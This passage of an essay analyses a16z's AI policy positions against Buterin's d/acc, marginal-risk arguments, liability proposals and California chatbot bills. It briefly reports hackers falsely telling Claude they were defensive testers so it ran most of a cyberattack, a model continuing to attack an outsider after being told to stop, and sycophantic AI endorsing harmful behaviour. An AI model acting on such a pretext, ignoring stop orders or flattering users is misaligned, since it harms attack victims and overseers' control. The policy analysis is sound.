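AI is harder to use for defence than for attack. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported the reasons given by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. An attacker's program can easily tell whether it has broken in, and a failure does the attacker little harm. A defender often can't tell whether a change has worked, and has to make it on a live system. An attacker whose AI agent succeeds only one time in ten can still break into 100 companies by targeting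 1,000. If a defender lets an agent make 1,000 changes to one company's network, even a 1 per cent error rate means ten mistakes, any of which might shut the company down. A human therefore has to check each risky change, which is slow. The NCSC is building the kind of system Andreessen wanted, called Cyber Shield, but Chismon wrote that nobody should rely on autonomous defence yet.

Defenders have still made gains. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand in a month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. CyberScoop noted outages in the United States that seem to come partly from all the patching, a side effect of the kind Chismon described. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National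 Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears the brush. If he is right, software will eventually be safer, which would vindicate Andreessen but wouldn't help the organisations harmed before then.

The NCSC's reassurance may also soon be out of date, because it described attacks that relied largely on cheap models. On 1 December the agency warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaws. The agency advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours.

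### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) takes the idea of defence much further than Andreessen's October manifesto, published six weeks earlier. Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it by even a decade would do great harm. But he thinks its direction matters as well as its speed, and he wants people to choose that direction deliberately. He calls this approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential.

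A technology favours defence if it does more to help people protect themselves than to help others attack them. Buterin compares such technologies to Switzerland's mountains, which make the country hard to invade and are part of the reason it can leave much power to its cantons, while the open steppes of Eurasia made self-government difficult. His examples of defensive technologies include secure software, faster vaccines, clean indoor air, and tools that help people tell truth from misinformation without a central censor.

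In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Buildings filter their air, cheap pocket devices detect the virus, and 60 per cent of people follow a device's instructions to wear a mask or stay home. The outbreak dies out within two months.

Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtering halves that to 1.5. If the 60 per cent who follow the advice pass on a third as much as everyone else, each case leads on average to

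1.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ⅓) = 0.9

new ones. Because this is below one, the outbreak shrinks. The method would work just as well if a terrorist had made the virus, even if the police never found out who it was. This is a large advantage over prosecution.

Buterin doesn't expect the search for profit to produce enough of these technologies. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and credits such successes to deliberate action rather than "an inexorable 'techno-capital machine'". A standard economic argument supports him. Suppose an air filter costs a café $100 and is worth $60 to the owner and $90 to the customers, who won't pay more for filtered air because they can't see the difference. The owner won't buy the filter, even though it is worth $150 in total. Weapons and hacking tools don't have this problem, because the person who pays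 for them gets the benefit.

Buterin admits that people will sometimes disagree about which technologies are defensive, and the answer can change with the user, as it does for the red-teaming software. Defensive acceleration is also mainly about attackers, so it offers little to a job applicant whom a hiring model has wrongly rejected.

Buterin concedes much more to AI safety than Andreessen does. In *My techno-optimism* he describes AI as a new type of mind that might overtake ours, as humans surpassed monkeys, and takes the risk of extinction seriously. In 2025 he wrote that the best objection to that essay had come from the AI safety community. The objection was that if superintelligence is only about six years away, there may not be time to build all the defences, so people also have to "slow down the bad".

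He offers two ways of doing this and prefers the milder one, legal liability. He would hold users liable first, because they decide what to do with an AI system. This is close to Andreessen's position. But many users are anonymous or too poor to pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would also hold developers and the companies that run AI services liable. He suggests making owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to do catastrophic harm, which would give the organisations that bought cheap technology a reason to spend more.

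If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that stops them unless three international bodies approve their use every week. This would leave laptops and other consumer devices alone, which counters Andreessen's prediction that controlling AI would take "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters". Rival powers would still have to accept the scheme, and somebody would have to stop chip makers from cheating. Buterin also fears that governments would exempt their armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

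### China and the essay's programme

Andreessen fears Chinese dominance in AI even more than misuse. He writes that China's leaders see AI as a means of "authoritarian population control, full stop", and expects them to spread it through 5G networks, development loans and apps like TikTok.

Part of this is well founded. The Chinese authorities have used face recognition and mass data collection to track Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and Chinese companies have sold surveillance equipment to many other governments. But "full stop" is wrong, since Chinese companies also use AI to run factories and sell goods, and they publish some of the best open models. An American lead would also do little for people in Xinjiang, because a government doesn't need the most advanced AI to watch its citizens.

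Buterin shares the fear of AI-assisted tyranny but doesn't confine it to one country. In the past, he writes, even a despot had limited attention and had to rely on subordinates who might refuse an order. AI could remove both limits for any government, or for a five-person board. He doubts that anyone should rely entirely on America's present and future morals.

Andreessen's remedy is to copy Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, which he sums up as "We win, they lose." He wants Western AI to become dominant everywhere, including inside China. The programme at the end of his essay is based on this strategy. It would leave companies and open-source developers free to build, and start-ups would get no subsidies. Governments would work with companies on defence against misuse and on disease, malnutrition and climate change.

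The parts about open source and China conflict, because anyone can download an open model, including the Chinese army. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to that army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military use. Meta replied that its licence prohibited this, but it had no practical way to enforce the licence in Beijing. Publishing an American model therefore gives up some of the lead Andreessen wants to keep, although it may still help the United States by keeping developers in other countries from depending on Chinese models.

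Closed models can help attackers too, but their makers can at least monitor how people use them. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack* describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude in 2025 against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests, and it carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. Anthropic detected the operation and closed the accounts. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, the model's developer could not have monitored its use or cut off its access.

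## How a16z came to argue from harmful uses

Andreessen gave his policy programme only a few paragraphs at the end of the June essay. Since 2024 his firm has published whole papers on AI policy, most of them much calmer in tone. In these papers, the firm says the law should punish fraud, discrimination and harm to children. It also opposes most rules on how companies build AI, as Andreessen did in 2023.

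### The Little Tech Agenda

In July 2024, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) said that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". It argued that big companies use their influence to get "a wall of laws and regulations" that new competitors can't climb. This repeats the June essay's argument about bootleggers, but with much less about the Baptists.

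"Little" describes a company's position in the market more than its size. A start-up that has raised a billion dollars still counts if it competes with Google.

Andreessen and Horowitz also said they would support politicians who supported Little Tech, oppose those who opposed it, and work with anyone in between, regardless of party or views on other issues.

A month later a16z (2024) wrote to Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophes. The firm called his aim of protecting Californians laudable but said the bill would not achieve it and would hinder investment. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

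### Marginal risk

That December Martin Casado, who had recorded the podcast with Andreessen about the June essay, proposed a test for which dangers deserve new rules. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024), he argued that governments should focus on marginal risk, an idea he credited to leading academics.

The best-known academic version is in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They compare the danger when a company publishes a large model for anyone to download with the harm people can already do using closed models or older tools such as search engines. They call the difference marginal risk.

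They set out six steps for measuring it:

1. Describe the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Estimate how much of the threat exists without open models.
3. Find out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Suppose a gang of phone fraudsters cheats 100 people a month without AI, and 1,000 with an open model that imitates voices. The model adds 900 victims a month. If banks then introduce a check that stops two-thirds of the fraud, whether or not the fraudsters use AI, the number of victims the model adds falls to 300.

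Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to measure how much risk open models added for most of the threats they examined, including bioweapons. The clearest exception was fake intimate images, where they thought open models already added considerable risk.

Casado defines marginal risk as "a new class of risk, introduced by a new technology", which existing policy can't handle without a fundamental change. His example is the computer worm, which didn't exist before computer networks. This definition is much harder to meet. The voice model in the example adds 900 victims a month, but fraud is not a new class of risk. Fake intimate images, the case where Kapoor and colleagues found the best evidence, wouldn't qualify either, because people made them with scissors and later with Photoshop. Casado thinks existing rules already apply to AI, so victims would still have some legal protection,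 but he would see no reason to write a new law.

Casado's definition suits AI safety better than anything else. An AI system that could evade human control would be a new class of risk by almost anyone's standard, and no older tool is a useful comparison. Casado objects that the evidence for such dangers consisted of research questions and hypotheticals. That was mostly fair in 2024, but it is less so after the 2026 tests, in which a model kept attacking an outsider after being told not to.

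Kapoor and colleagues also differed from Casado in what they concluded from the lack of evidence. They asked for more research, while he wrote that AI "appears to be tremendously safe". Some evidence supported his view. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, and much stronger models had since been sold for years without the feared results. Deepfakes didn't decide the 2024 presidential election either.

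His other examples are cars that drive more safely than people and systems that diagnose better than doctors. But regulators check both kinds of AI before the public relies on them. A company needs a state permit to run driverless taxis in California, and diagnostic software usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration.

### Use-based regulation

Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, turned this preference for existing rules into a general principle. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone, an approach usually called use-based regulation. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, he wrote, the law holds the attacker responsible, and nobody passes a separate law on making hammers. Similarly, the United States regulated browsers and websites but not the protocols that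 carry data between computers.

Perault's examples of harmful uses are fraud, civil rights violations and sharing intimate images without consent. In the June essay, Andreessen had listed only crimes such as hacking and terrorism. Perault's list is broader, because civil rights and consumer protection law apply even to companies that harm people unintentionally. He also accepted that enforcement costs money, writing that prosecutors might need technical training and agencies would have to share information.

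The hammer comparison suits a small model that sorts invoices, because its owner can see what it does and it does nothing until someone uses it. But governments do regulate how companies make cars, aircraft and medicines, because a hidden defect can kill people even when nobody misuses the product. An AI agent that deceives a stranger to finish its task has that kind of defect, and a law against harmful use has nobody obvious to punish because no user intended the harm.

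Perault's stronger point is that rules on development often fail to prevent the harms they target. A company can file every required document about its model, and a criminal can still use the model for fraud. Money spent on catching fraudsters may well reduce fraud more than money spent on enforcing such rules. This argument works for harms that somebody commits deliberately and investigators can trace. It works less well for hiring models, whose faults may be discovered only in an audit.

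### The federal roadmap

*A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* is a16z's fullest statement of its position. It seems to date from late 2025, since it quotes a veto message that Newsom issued that October. Four of its nine parts are proposals for the government to spend money on worker training, computing power and energy, and research, and to use AI to improve public services. The other five concern rules.

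a16z's first proposal is to punish harmful uses of AI. If a company uses an AI tool that "discriminates in hiring or housing, civil rights law should apply". The firm wants Congress to state this explicitly, give agencies the staff to bring cases, and have the Justice Department look for gaps in the law. It says any new law to fill a gap should focus on marginal risk.

The part on children goes furthest beyond the 2023 essays. a16z says children under 13 shouldn't use AI services without a parent's consent. For older minors, it says companies should offer parents controls over privacy, content and hours of use, and tell the child that the system is neither human nor a therapist. It also says companies should have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

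On national security, a16z suggests that a technical government office test models for their usefulness in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and for "the ability to evade human control". Two years earlier, Andreessen had called the fear that AI could do this a category error. But the proposal doesn't require companies to submit their models, and a16z doesn't explain what should happen to a model that does badly.

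In the same part, a16z warns that AI could let many more people carry out attacks that only the most sophisticated hackers can manage today. It then concludes that AI "does not create net-new incremental risk", because AI helps defenders too. That follows only if the two effects cancel out, which Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step is meant to measure. Britain's experience in autumn 2026 suggests that attackers have gained more so far.

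The roadmap also proposes a label of "AI model facts", which the firm compares to the nutrition information on food. Developers of powerful models would have to disclose:

- who built the model
- when they released it, and what period its training data covers
- its intended uses, and whether it handles text, images or sound
- the languages it supports
- its terms of service or licence

Publishing these facts costs little, which matters to a16z because it fears that start-ups can't afford to publish more. But a buyer couldn't learn from them whether the model failed a safety test or treats some applicants worse than others.

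Finally, Congress would make the rules for building models, and states would police harmful uses within their borders.

| Subject | Andreessen's essays, 2023 | a16z's policy papers, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | A "category error", and one name for a campaign against technology | "Angst" in Casado's title; later, government tests for weapons capabilities and evading human control |
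| Bias | A parenthesis that pairs it with hate speech | Civil rights law should apply when AI discriminates |
| Children | Every child gets an AI tutor | Parental controls, crisis procedures, and parental consent for under-13s |
| New law | Enforce existing law, and ban a new bad use if someone finds one | Enforce existing law, fill proven gaps, and let Congress govern how companies build models |

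The firm's view of new law has changed least, and the papers mostly add detail to it.

### Who would pay for the harm

Punishing harmful use requires deciding who the wrongdoer is. a16z's 2026 *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* offers ten principles for doing so. The main one is a presumption that the user is liable for whatever an AI system produces in response to a prompt. This presumption is rebuttable, so a victim could still win against the developer with evidence that the developer was at fault, for example for designing the product to do wrong.

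This would probably catch the seller of a nudification app. It would help less against the company behind a general chatbot like Grok, whose users had asked for the fake pictures. The presumption also fits badly when the user is the victim, as in the death of Sewell Setzer. The firm says that children, medicine and mental health may need special rules, but doesn't say what those rules should be.

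Other principles would limit what a developer pays. a16z suggests caps on damages, a deadline for suing that runs from a product's release, and several liability instead of joint and several liability. Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one of those responsible, while several liability makes each pay only in proportion to their fault.

Suppose a swindler uses a chatbot to cheat someone out of $1 million. A court finds the swindler 80 per cent at fault and the developer 20 per cent, and the swindler has no money. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays the full $1 million. Under several liability, it pays $200,000, and the victim loses the other $800,000.

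The rule also affects whether the fraud happens. If a $300,000 safeguard would have prevented it, society gains by having the safeguard, but a developer that expects to pay only $200,000 saves money by leaving it out. Lawyers therefore often favor putting liability on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, and with AI that may be the developer.

a16z considers this argument and gives a sensible reply. A developer that feared huge damages might make its chatbot refuse whole subjects, and honest users would lose something too. If the safeguard in the example made the chatbot worth $1 million less to them, it would be better not to have it. But this is a reason to count the cost to users when a court decides what precautions were reasonable. It doesn't explain why the victim should bear the swindler's share.

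The firm would also prefer that public officials, not private litigants, bring cases over how companies develop AI. It thinks this would spare start-ups from weak lawsuits. But victims would then depend on officials who may have other priorities, as people with claims of adverse impact found in 2025.

### Companion chatbots

California gave these principles an early test in September 2025, when its legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots. SB 243 required companies to tell users they were talking to a machine, maintain a procedure for users who mention suicide, and take reasonable steps to keep sexual material from minors. AB 1064 went further, banning companies from offering companions to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm.

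The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups led by a16z and Y Combinator, asked Newsom to veto AB 1064 and SB 243. Lima-Strong (2025) obtained its letters for *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. In them, the network argued that AB 1064 would create "sweeping liability" for responsible innovators, and that SB 243 would invite speculative lawsuits that small companies could not easily absorb. In its public statement, the network called AB 1064 well-intentioned but overly broad.

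The objection to AB 1064 had some merit. No developer can promise that a chatbot will never say something harmful, so the bill might have kept teenagers away from useful products as well as dangerous ones. In his veto message, reproduced in a California Legislature analysis, Newsom similarly wrote that the bill's restrictions were too broad. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar industry campaign.

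The letter against SB 243 is harder to reconcile with the firm's papers. Several trade groups for larger technology companies had come to support the bill after legislators weakened it. Within months of Newsom signing it, a16z recommended much the same protections in its roadmap: disclosure that the system is AI, and a procedure for users in crisis. These were the coalition's letters, and a16z may not have agreed with every word. The most likely reason for the opposition is the bill's enforcement clause, which lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation and recover legal fees, making the protections much more expensive for companies than they would be if nobody could sue.

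In 2026 legislators tried again with two similar bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), AB 2023 would require annual risk assessments and independent audits, let parents set time limits, and ban the sale of children's data for unauthorised purposes. Companies would have to notify a connected parent within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of serious harm. Public prosecutors could seek up to $15,000 per intentional violation, and injured children could sue.

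The coalition opposed AB 2023, complaining that it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026). The coalition also opposed SB 1119 unless it was amended. The committee's *SB 1119* lists three objections from the coalition: audits and risk assessments would cost start-ups too much, the limits on data were too strict, and a ban on excessive "sycophancy" was too vague and invited censorship.

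Sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with whatever they believe, is a real danger for a child who tells a chatbot that life isn't worth living. The committee cited research in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people did. But a company needs to know how much agreement is excessive, and the committee's staff conceded that the author might want to clarify the definition. They did not accept the free-speech argument, because they thought the government may restrict an AI that operates on its own.

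The coalition also ran more than 90 advertisements on California politics in three months of 2025. Over two dozen attacked AB 1064, and dozens more attacked another AI bill by the same legislator, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Lima-Strong doesn't name the second bill, but it may have been one of two other bills of hers from that year, one on automated decisions about things like jobs and housing and the other on copyright.

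### State laws and the cost to start-ups

In its papers, the firm accepts that states may police harmful uses, but it has also supported measures that would have stopped states from doing so. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws about AI. The moratorium exempted criminal penalties and general laws, such as those against fraud, but covered many rules written specifically for chatbots or automated decisions. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. In a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, a discussion recorded later that year, Perault said the firm had supported the moratorium, though he understood why state legislators felt it undermined their duty to act.

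In the same discussion, Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, compared AI regulation to car regulation. California may set its own speed limits, he said, but it would cause chaos if it redesigned the engine of every car in the country. Some laws affect both how people use AI and how it develops. Frazier put Colorado's AI Act among the laws that change how AI develops, yet much of it concerns companies that use AI to decide who gets a job or a loan.

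President Trump returned to the subject in December 2025, when he ordered federal agencies to challenge burdensome state laws. His executive order criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. The Revolving Door Project's critical dossier, *Marc Andreessen*, cites a Bloomberg report that a16z helped influence the order. A month before the order, Andreessen had written on X, "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer."

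That remark rests on the same argument about fixed costs that Sacks later made against Amodei's proposals. Two a16z lawyers, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), turned it into a legal argument in *The Evidence Gap*. Under American constitutional doctrine, courts may strike down a state law if it burdens commerce in other states too heavily for the benefit it brings. Ramaswamy and Perault argued that judges almost never have the data to weigh these costs and benefits well.

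SB 1119 shows that the compliance costs are real. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, told the committee that the bill would give companies a second set of duties on top of those in SB 243. They might need two procedures for the same suicidal user, one of which required notifying a parent, and they would have two standards for sexual material and two for reminders during long conversations. If one state can produce this much duplication in two years, 50 states could produce far more. The committee's staff agreed that the bill's author might want to align it with existing law.

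One answer from critics is to exempt small developers. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a16z opposed it anyway. Yet the firm's own roadmap includes a similar exemption, under which less powerful models would not need a label. Deciding where to set the threshold is difficult, as Perault discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. The firm could also reply that start-ups build on open models from large companies, so a rule that discourages Meta from publishing a model indirectly affects start-ups too. That concern is reasonable, but it is separate from the cost of paperwork.

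The large companies' own behaviour is further evidence against the idea that these laws protect them. TechNet opposed AB 1064, and so did the Chamber of Progress, which Google, Apple and Amazon help to fund. Each group reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, compared with $40,000 for the American Innovators Network. Companies acting like Yandle's bootleggers would have supported the bill, or at least kept quiet, if they had expected it to shut out competitors. But a big company may also dislike a rule that hurts its small rivals even more.

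The cost argument is strongest for AB 2023, which exempted universities and employers but not small companies. An annual audit could be a serious expense for a ten-person firm. But a chatbot is no less dangerous to a child when a small company makes it. Character.AI was a start-up, and a16z invested in it.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025 the firm began to act on the threat it had made in the Little Tech Agenda to oppose unfriendly politicians. It helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that its other supporters included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI company Perplexity. The network planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, and to counter the case for regulation made by researchers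 such as Geoffrey Hinton.

The network wants light regulation and a single federal law that would override state rules. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's database of political spending, says the overridden rules would include stronger ones on consumer protection and liability. That override sounds broader than what the roadmap proposes, which would let states keep enforcing their consumer protection laws. The two could be compatible if Congress overrode only rules written specifically for AI.

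By early December 2026 the network's super PACs had reported raising $80.8 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. Together the four supplied about 93 per cent of the total. The filings probably don't show all the money, because an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million.

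The network has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. It copied this arrangement from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. According to Citation Needed, it spent $37.6 million directly on 50 races:

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | 50% |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | 28% |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | 22% |
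| Opposing Republicans | $0 | 0% |

All of the money against Democrats went toward opposing Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who ran for Congress in 2026. He had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't apply to small start-ups, so Little Tech had little direct reason to fear it. Some of Think Big's advertisements attacked Bores for his former job at Palantir, because American immigration police use the company's software.

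Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, but this doesn't show that Leading the Future's spending against him worked. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him, nearly twice as much as Leading the Future spent against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

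Public First also has corporate backing. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic has given millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money is spent on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) criticises both sides for drowning out ordinary voters, and counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterm elections.

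After the primaries, Leading the Future became more careful. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the industry had noticed how unpopular AI had become, especially data centre construction.

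The network spent about $5 million, its largest outlay on a close race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left.

Some of its allies had already lost patience. On 1 October, Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman had told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give the network another $25 million and had called the matter a distraction. Later that month, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

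## What rejecting both agendas shows about appeals to present harms

People who tell governments to focus on real harms evidently don't all want the same thing. When a16z asks legislators to punish fraud and discrimination and to stop writing rules about speculative dangers, it sounds rather like the AI ethics researchers who answered the pause letter in March 2023. But Andreessen had dismissed those researchers along with AI safety, and the start-up coalition his firm helps lead later opposed several bills on present harms.

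### Three claims about real harms

The advice to focus on real harms can express at least three different claims:

- The priority claim is that harms AI already causes should get money, attention and law before possible future catastrophes do.
- The evidence claim is that governments should write new rules only against harms that somebody has demonstrated.
- The conduct claim is that the law should punish people who use AI to do harm and leave the people who build it alone.

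They would lead to different votes if a legislature were considering one bill to require safety tests for the most capable models and another to make companies pay for outside audits of the hiring software they sell.

| Claim | Safety tests for the most capable models | Audits of hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | This can wait | Pass this first |
| Evidence | Oppose until someone demonstrates the danger | Support if studies find unfair rejections |
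| Conduct | Oppose, because it regulates builders | Oppose, and sue employers who discriminate |

Only the priority claim commits a speaker to supporting work on present harms. If the legislature's staff spend 40 hours a month on catastrophic risk, somebody who makes the priority claim wants them to spend those hours on present harms, such as problems with hiring software. Somebody who makes only the evidence claim or the conduct claim could be just as happy if the staff spent the time on road repairs. This isn't dishonest, since that person may sincerely think existing law is good enough.

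Andreessen makes the evidence claim in the June essay when he asks for a testable hypothesis, and the conduct claim when he says that existing law covers nearly every bad use of AI. He makes neither in the October manifesto. Near its end, he takes up the complaint that "machines make decisions for us", which is close to what ethics researchers say about loans and hiring. He calls it "undoubtedly true", but thinks the freedom that comes from material abundance more than makes up for it. That may be right for society as a whole, but it does little for an applicant whom the software wrongly rejected. Society could also have the abundance and still correct the software.

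The firm's later papers mostly combine the evidence and conduct claims. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) told the Trump administration to "Regulate harms, not AI model development" and warned against requirements based on "speculative fear". In their summary, they also suggest that the government support new jobs such as labelling data for AI, as China does. They don't mention the working conditions there, though ethics researchers have written a good deal about these workers, many of whom earn little and spend their days looking at disturbing material.

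The priority claim is clearest in a16z's podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026). Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, said that remote risks were getting attention at the expense of "the prosaic risks that we're seeing happening every day", which people should address more urgently. He didn't say which risks he meant, and he had just been talking about the popularity of Chinese open models. Later he mentioned unfair lending and hiring, but as examples of what the law already forbids. His answer to the everyday risks was mostly to enforce existing law, which is the conduct claim again, though he also wanted legislators to look for gaps and fill them with laws that apply to any technology.

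### Andreessen's own distraction argument

Andreessen makes a distraction argument, as ethics researchers do. In the text on a16z's website, he writes that a moral panic inflates a possibly legitimate worry until it becomes "harder to confront actually serious concerns". He later proposes redirecting the effort people spend on "the futile prospect of banning AI" to defence, which he is sure would make the world much safer.

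The two arguments differ in where the freed effort would go. Andreessen wants people to work on "cyberdefense", biological defence and "hunting terrorists", and he wants the West to beat China. He doesn't mention bias or working conditions here. His list of "ungrounded panics" includes killer AI, "harmful" AI (the quotation marks are his), job-destroying AI and inequality-generating AI, so by his account research on how AI affects wages is part of the distraction.

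Casado made another version of the argument in his 2024 article on marginal risk, complaining that organisations worried about extinction, jobs and copyright were so loud that they could drown out "legitimate concerns over AI policy overreach".

| Who made the argument | What takes up too much attention | What gets too little |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru and her co-authors, 2023 | The imagined powers of future machines | Exploited workers, taken data, synthetic media and concentrated power |
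| Andreessen, June 2023 | Killer AI, "harmful" output, lost jobs and inequality | Crime, terrorism and China |
| Casado, 2024 | Anxieties about AI in general | The danger of too much regulation |
| Ramaswamy, 2026 | Remote risks | Everyday risks |

Andreessen had a point about defence, as the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 showed. But few people who campaign for a pause would otherwise be securing hospital networks. Much AI safety work is also already defensive, including AISI's tests of how well models can hack, so less effort could be moved to defence than he supposes.

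### Four explanations of the later papers

In 2023 Andreessen hardly mentioned discrimination, but by late 2025 his firm wanted Congress to fund civil rights cases against people who use AI to discriminate. The change has several possible explanations, which can overlap.

One explanation is opportunism. Concern about present harms is popular and extinction sounds far-fetched, so a firm that dislikes a safety bill can gain by talking about fraud. If so, the firm's concern should be strongest when it opposes a safety bill and weakest when a bill on present harms comes up for a vote. The coalition's request that Newsom veto SB 243, a few months before a16z recommended similar protections for children, fits that pattern well. So does Ramaswamy's account in the podcast of how the firm became so active in AI policy. He said the "big eye opener" was an executive order by President Biden, which singled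 out models trained with a lot of computing power and questioned the value of open ones. He gave no example of AI harming someone.

The timing of the roadmap also fits. In July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected that it would leave children and musicians unprotected. a16z still wanted Congress to limit state laws, so it had good reason to offer something for children, and The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* said that some of the roadmap's suggestions might gain traction. But a16z gives a different commercial reason in the roadmap. Its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it loses money if the public stops trusting AI products. That would be a reason to support parental controls even if nobody had proposed a safety bill.

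Alternatively, the firm may have held all along that only unlawful conduct counts as harm. This would be more plausible if it had said so before any bill was at stake, and if it supported enforcing the law even when that hurts AI companies. Its record of saying so is fairly good. Andreessen wrote in June 2023 that existing law was enough, and Ramaswamy traces the idea to much older disputes over encryption and the internet, in which he says Andreessen took part. Ramaswamy's best example is malware. Writing it isn't a crime, because security testers need it, but using it to break into someone's computer is.

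The firm does less well on enforcement. Builders copy books and pictures to train models, and whether copyright law allows this has been in dispute. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked the administration to clarify that it does, rather than leave the question to the courts. The roadmap asks for more money for civil rights enforcement but doesn't mention that Trump had told agencies to give adverse-impact claims low priority.

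The principle also doesn't help legislators, because they decide what is unlawful and so can't use the present law to find out what counts as harm. Sexual deepfakes hurt women long before publishing them became a federal crime. Andreessen himself needs an idea of harm that doesn't depend on the law, because he is willing to ban new bad uses of AI.

The firm might also have changed its mind. The best evidence would be somebody there saying that the 2023 essays were wrong, or a shift that followed a new finding. The roadmap's proposal to test whether models can evade human control is a sign that it did. But a16z reissued Horowitz and Andreessen's conversation about the manifesto only weeks later. In the podcast from the same month, Casado said that the precautionary principle had "just not worked for innovation", much as Andreessen had said in 2023.

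The last explanation, a partial one, is that different people wrote the documents. An investor wrote the essays, while lawyers and policy specialists wrote most of the papers. Ramaswamy is a former prosecutor, who will naturally think of harm as something a person does in breach of a law. But authorship can't be the whole explanation, because the policy staff mostly agree with Andreessen and the other investors on substance. Casado, an investor, makes the same case as the lawyers. Andreessen signed the Little Tech Agenda, and the March 2025 recommendations represent the firm's position.

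A combination of explanations seems to fit the record best. Since 2023, a16z has consistently held that governments should leave AI development alone, a principle that is more about building AI than about harm. The lawyers found a better argument for it than Andreessen had, and they seem to take discrimination more seriously than he did. Opportunism explains only why support for protecting children weakened when a bill would have let their families sue. Evidence of a real change of view is the hardest to find.

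### Testing an appeal to present harms

Outsiders can check what someone who appeals to present harms does next, even though they can't know what the firm's partners are thinking. The same checks work for any company, politician or researcher.

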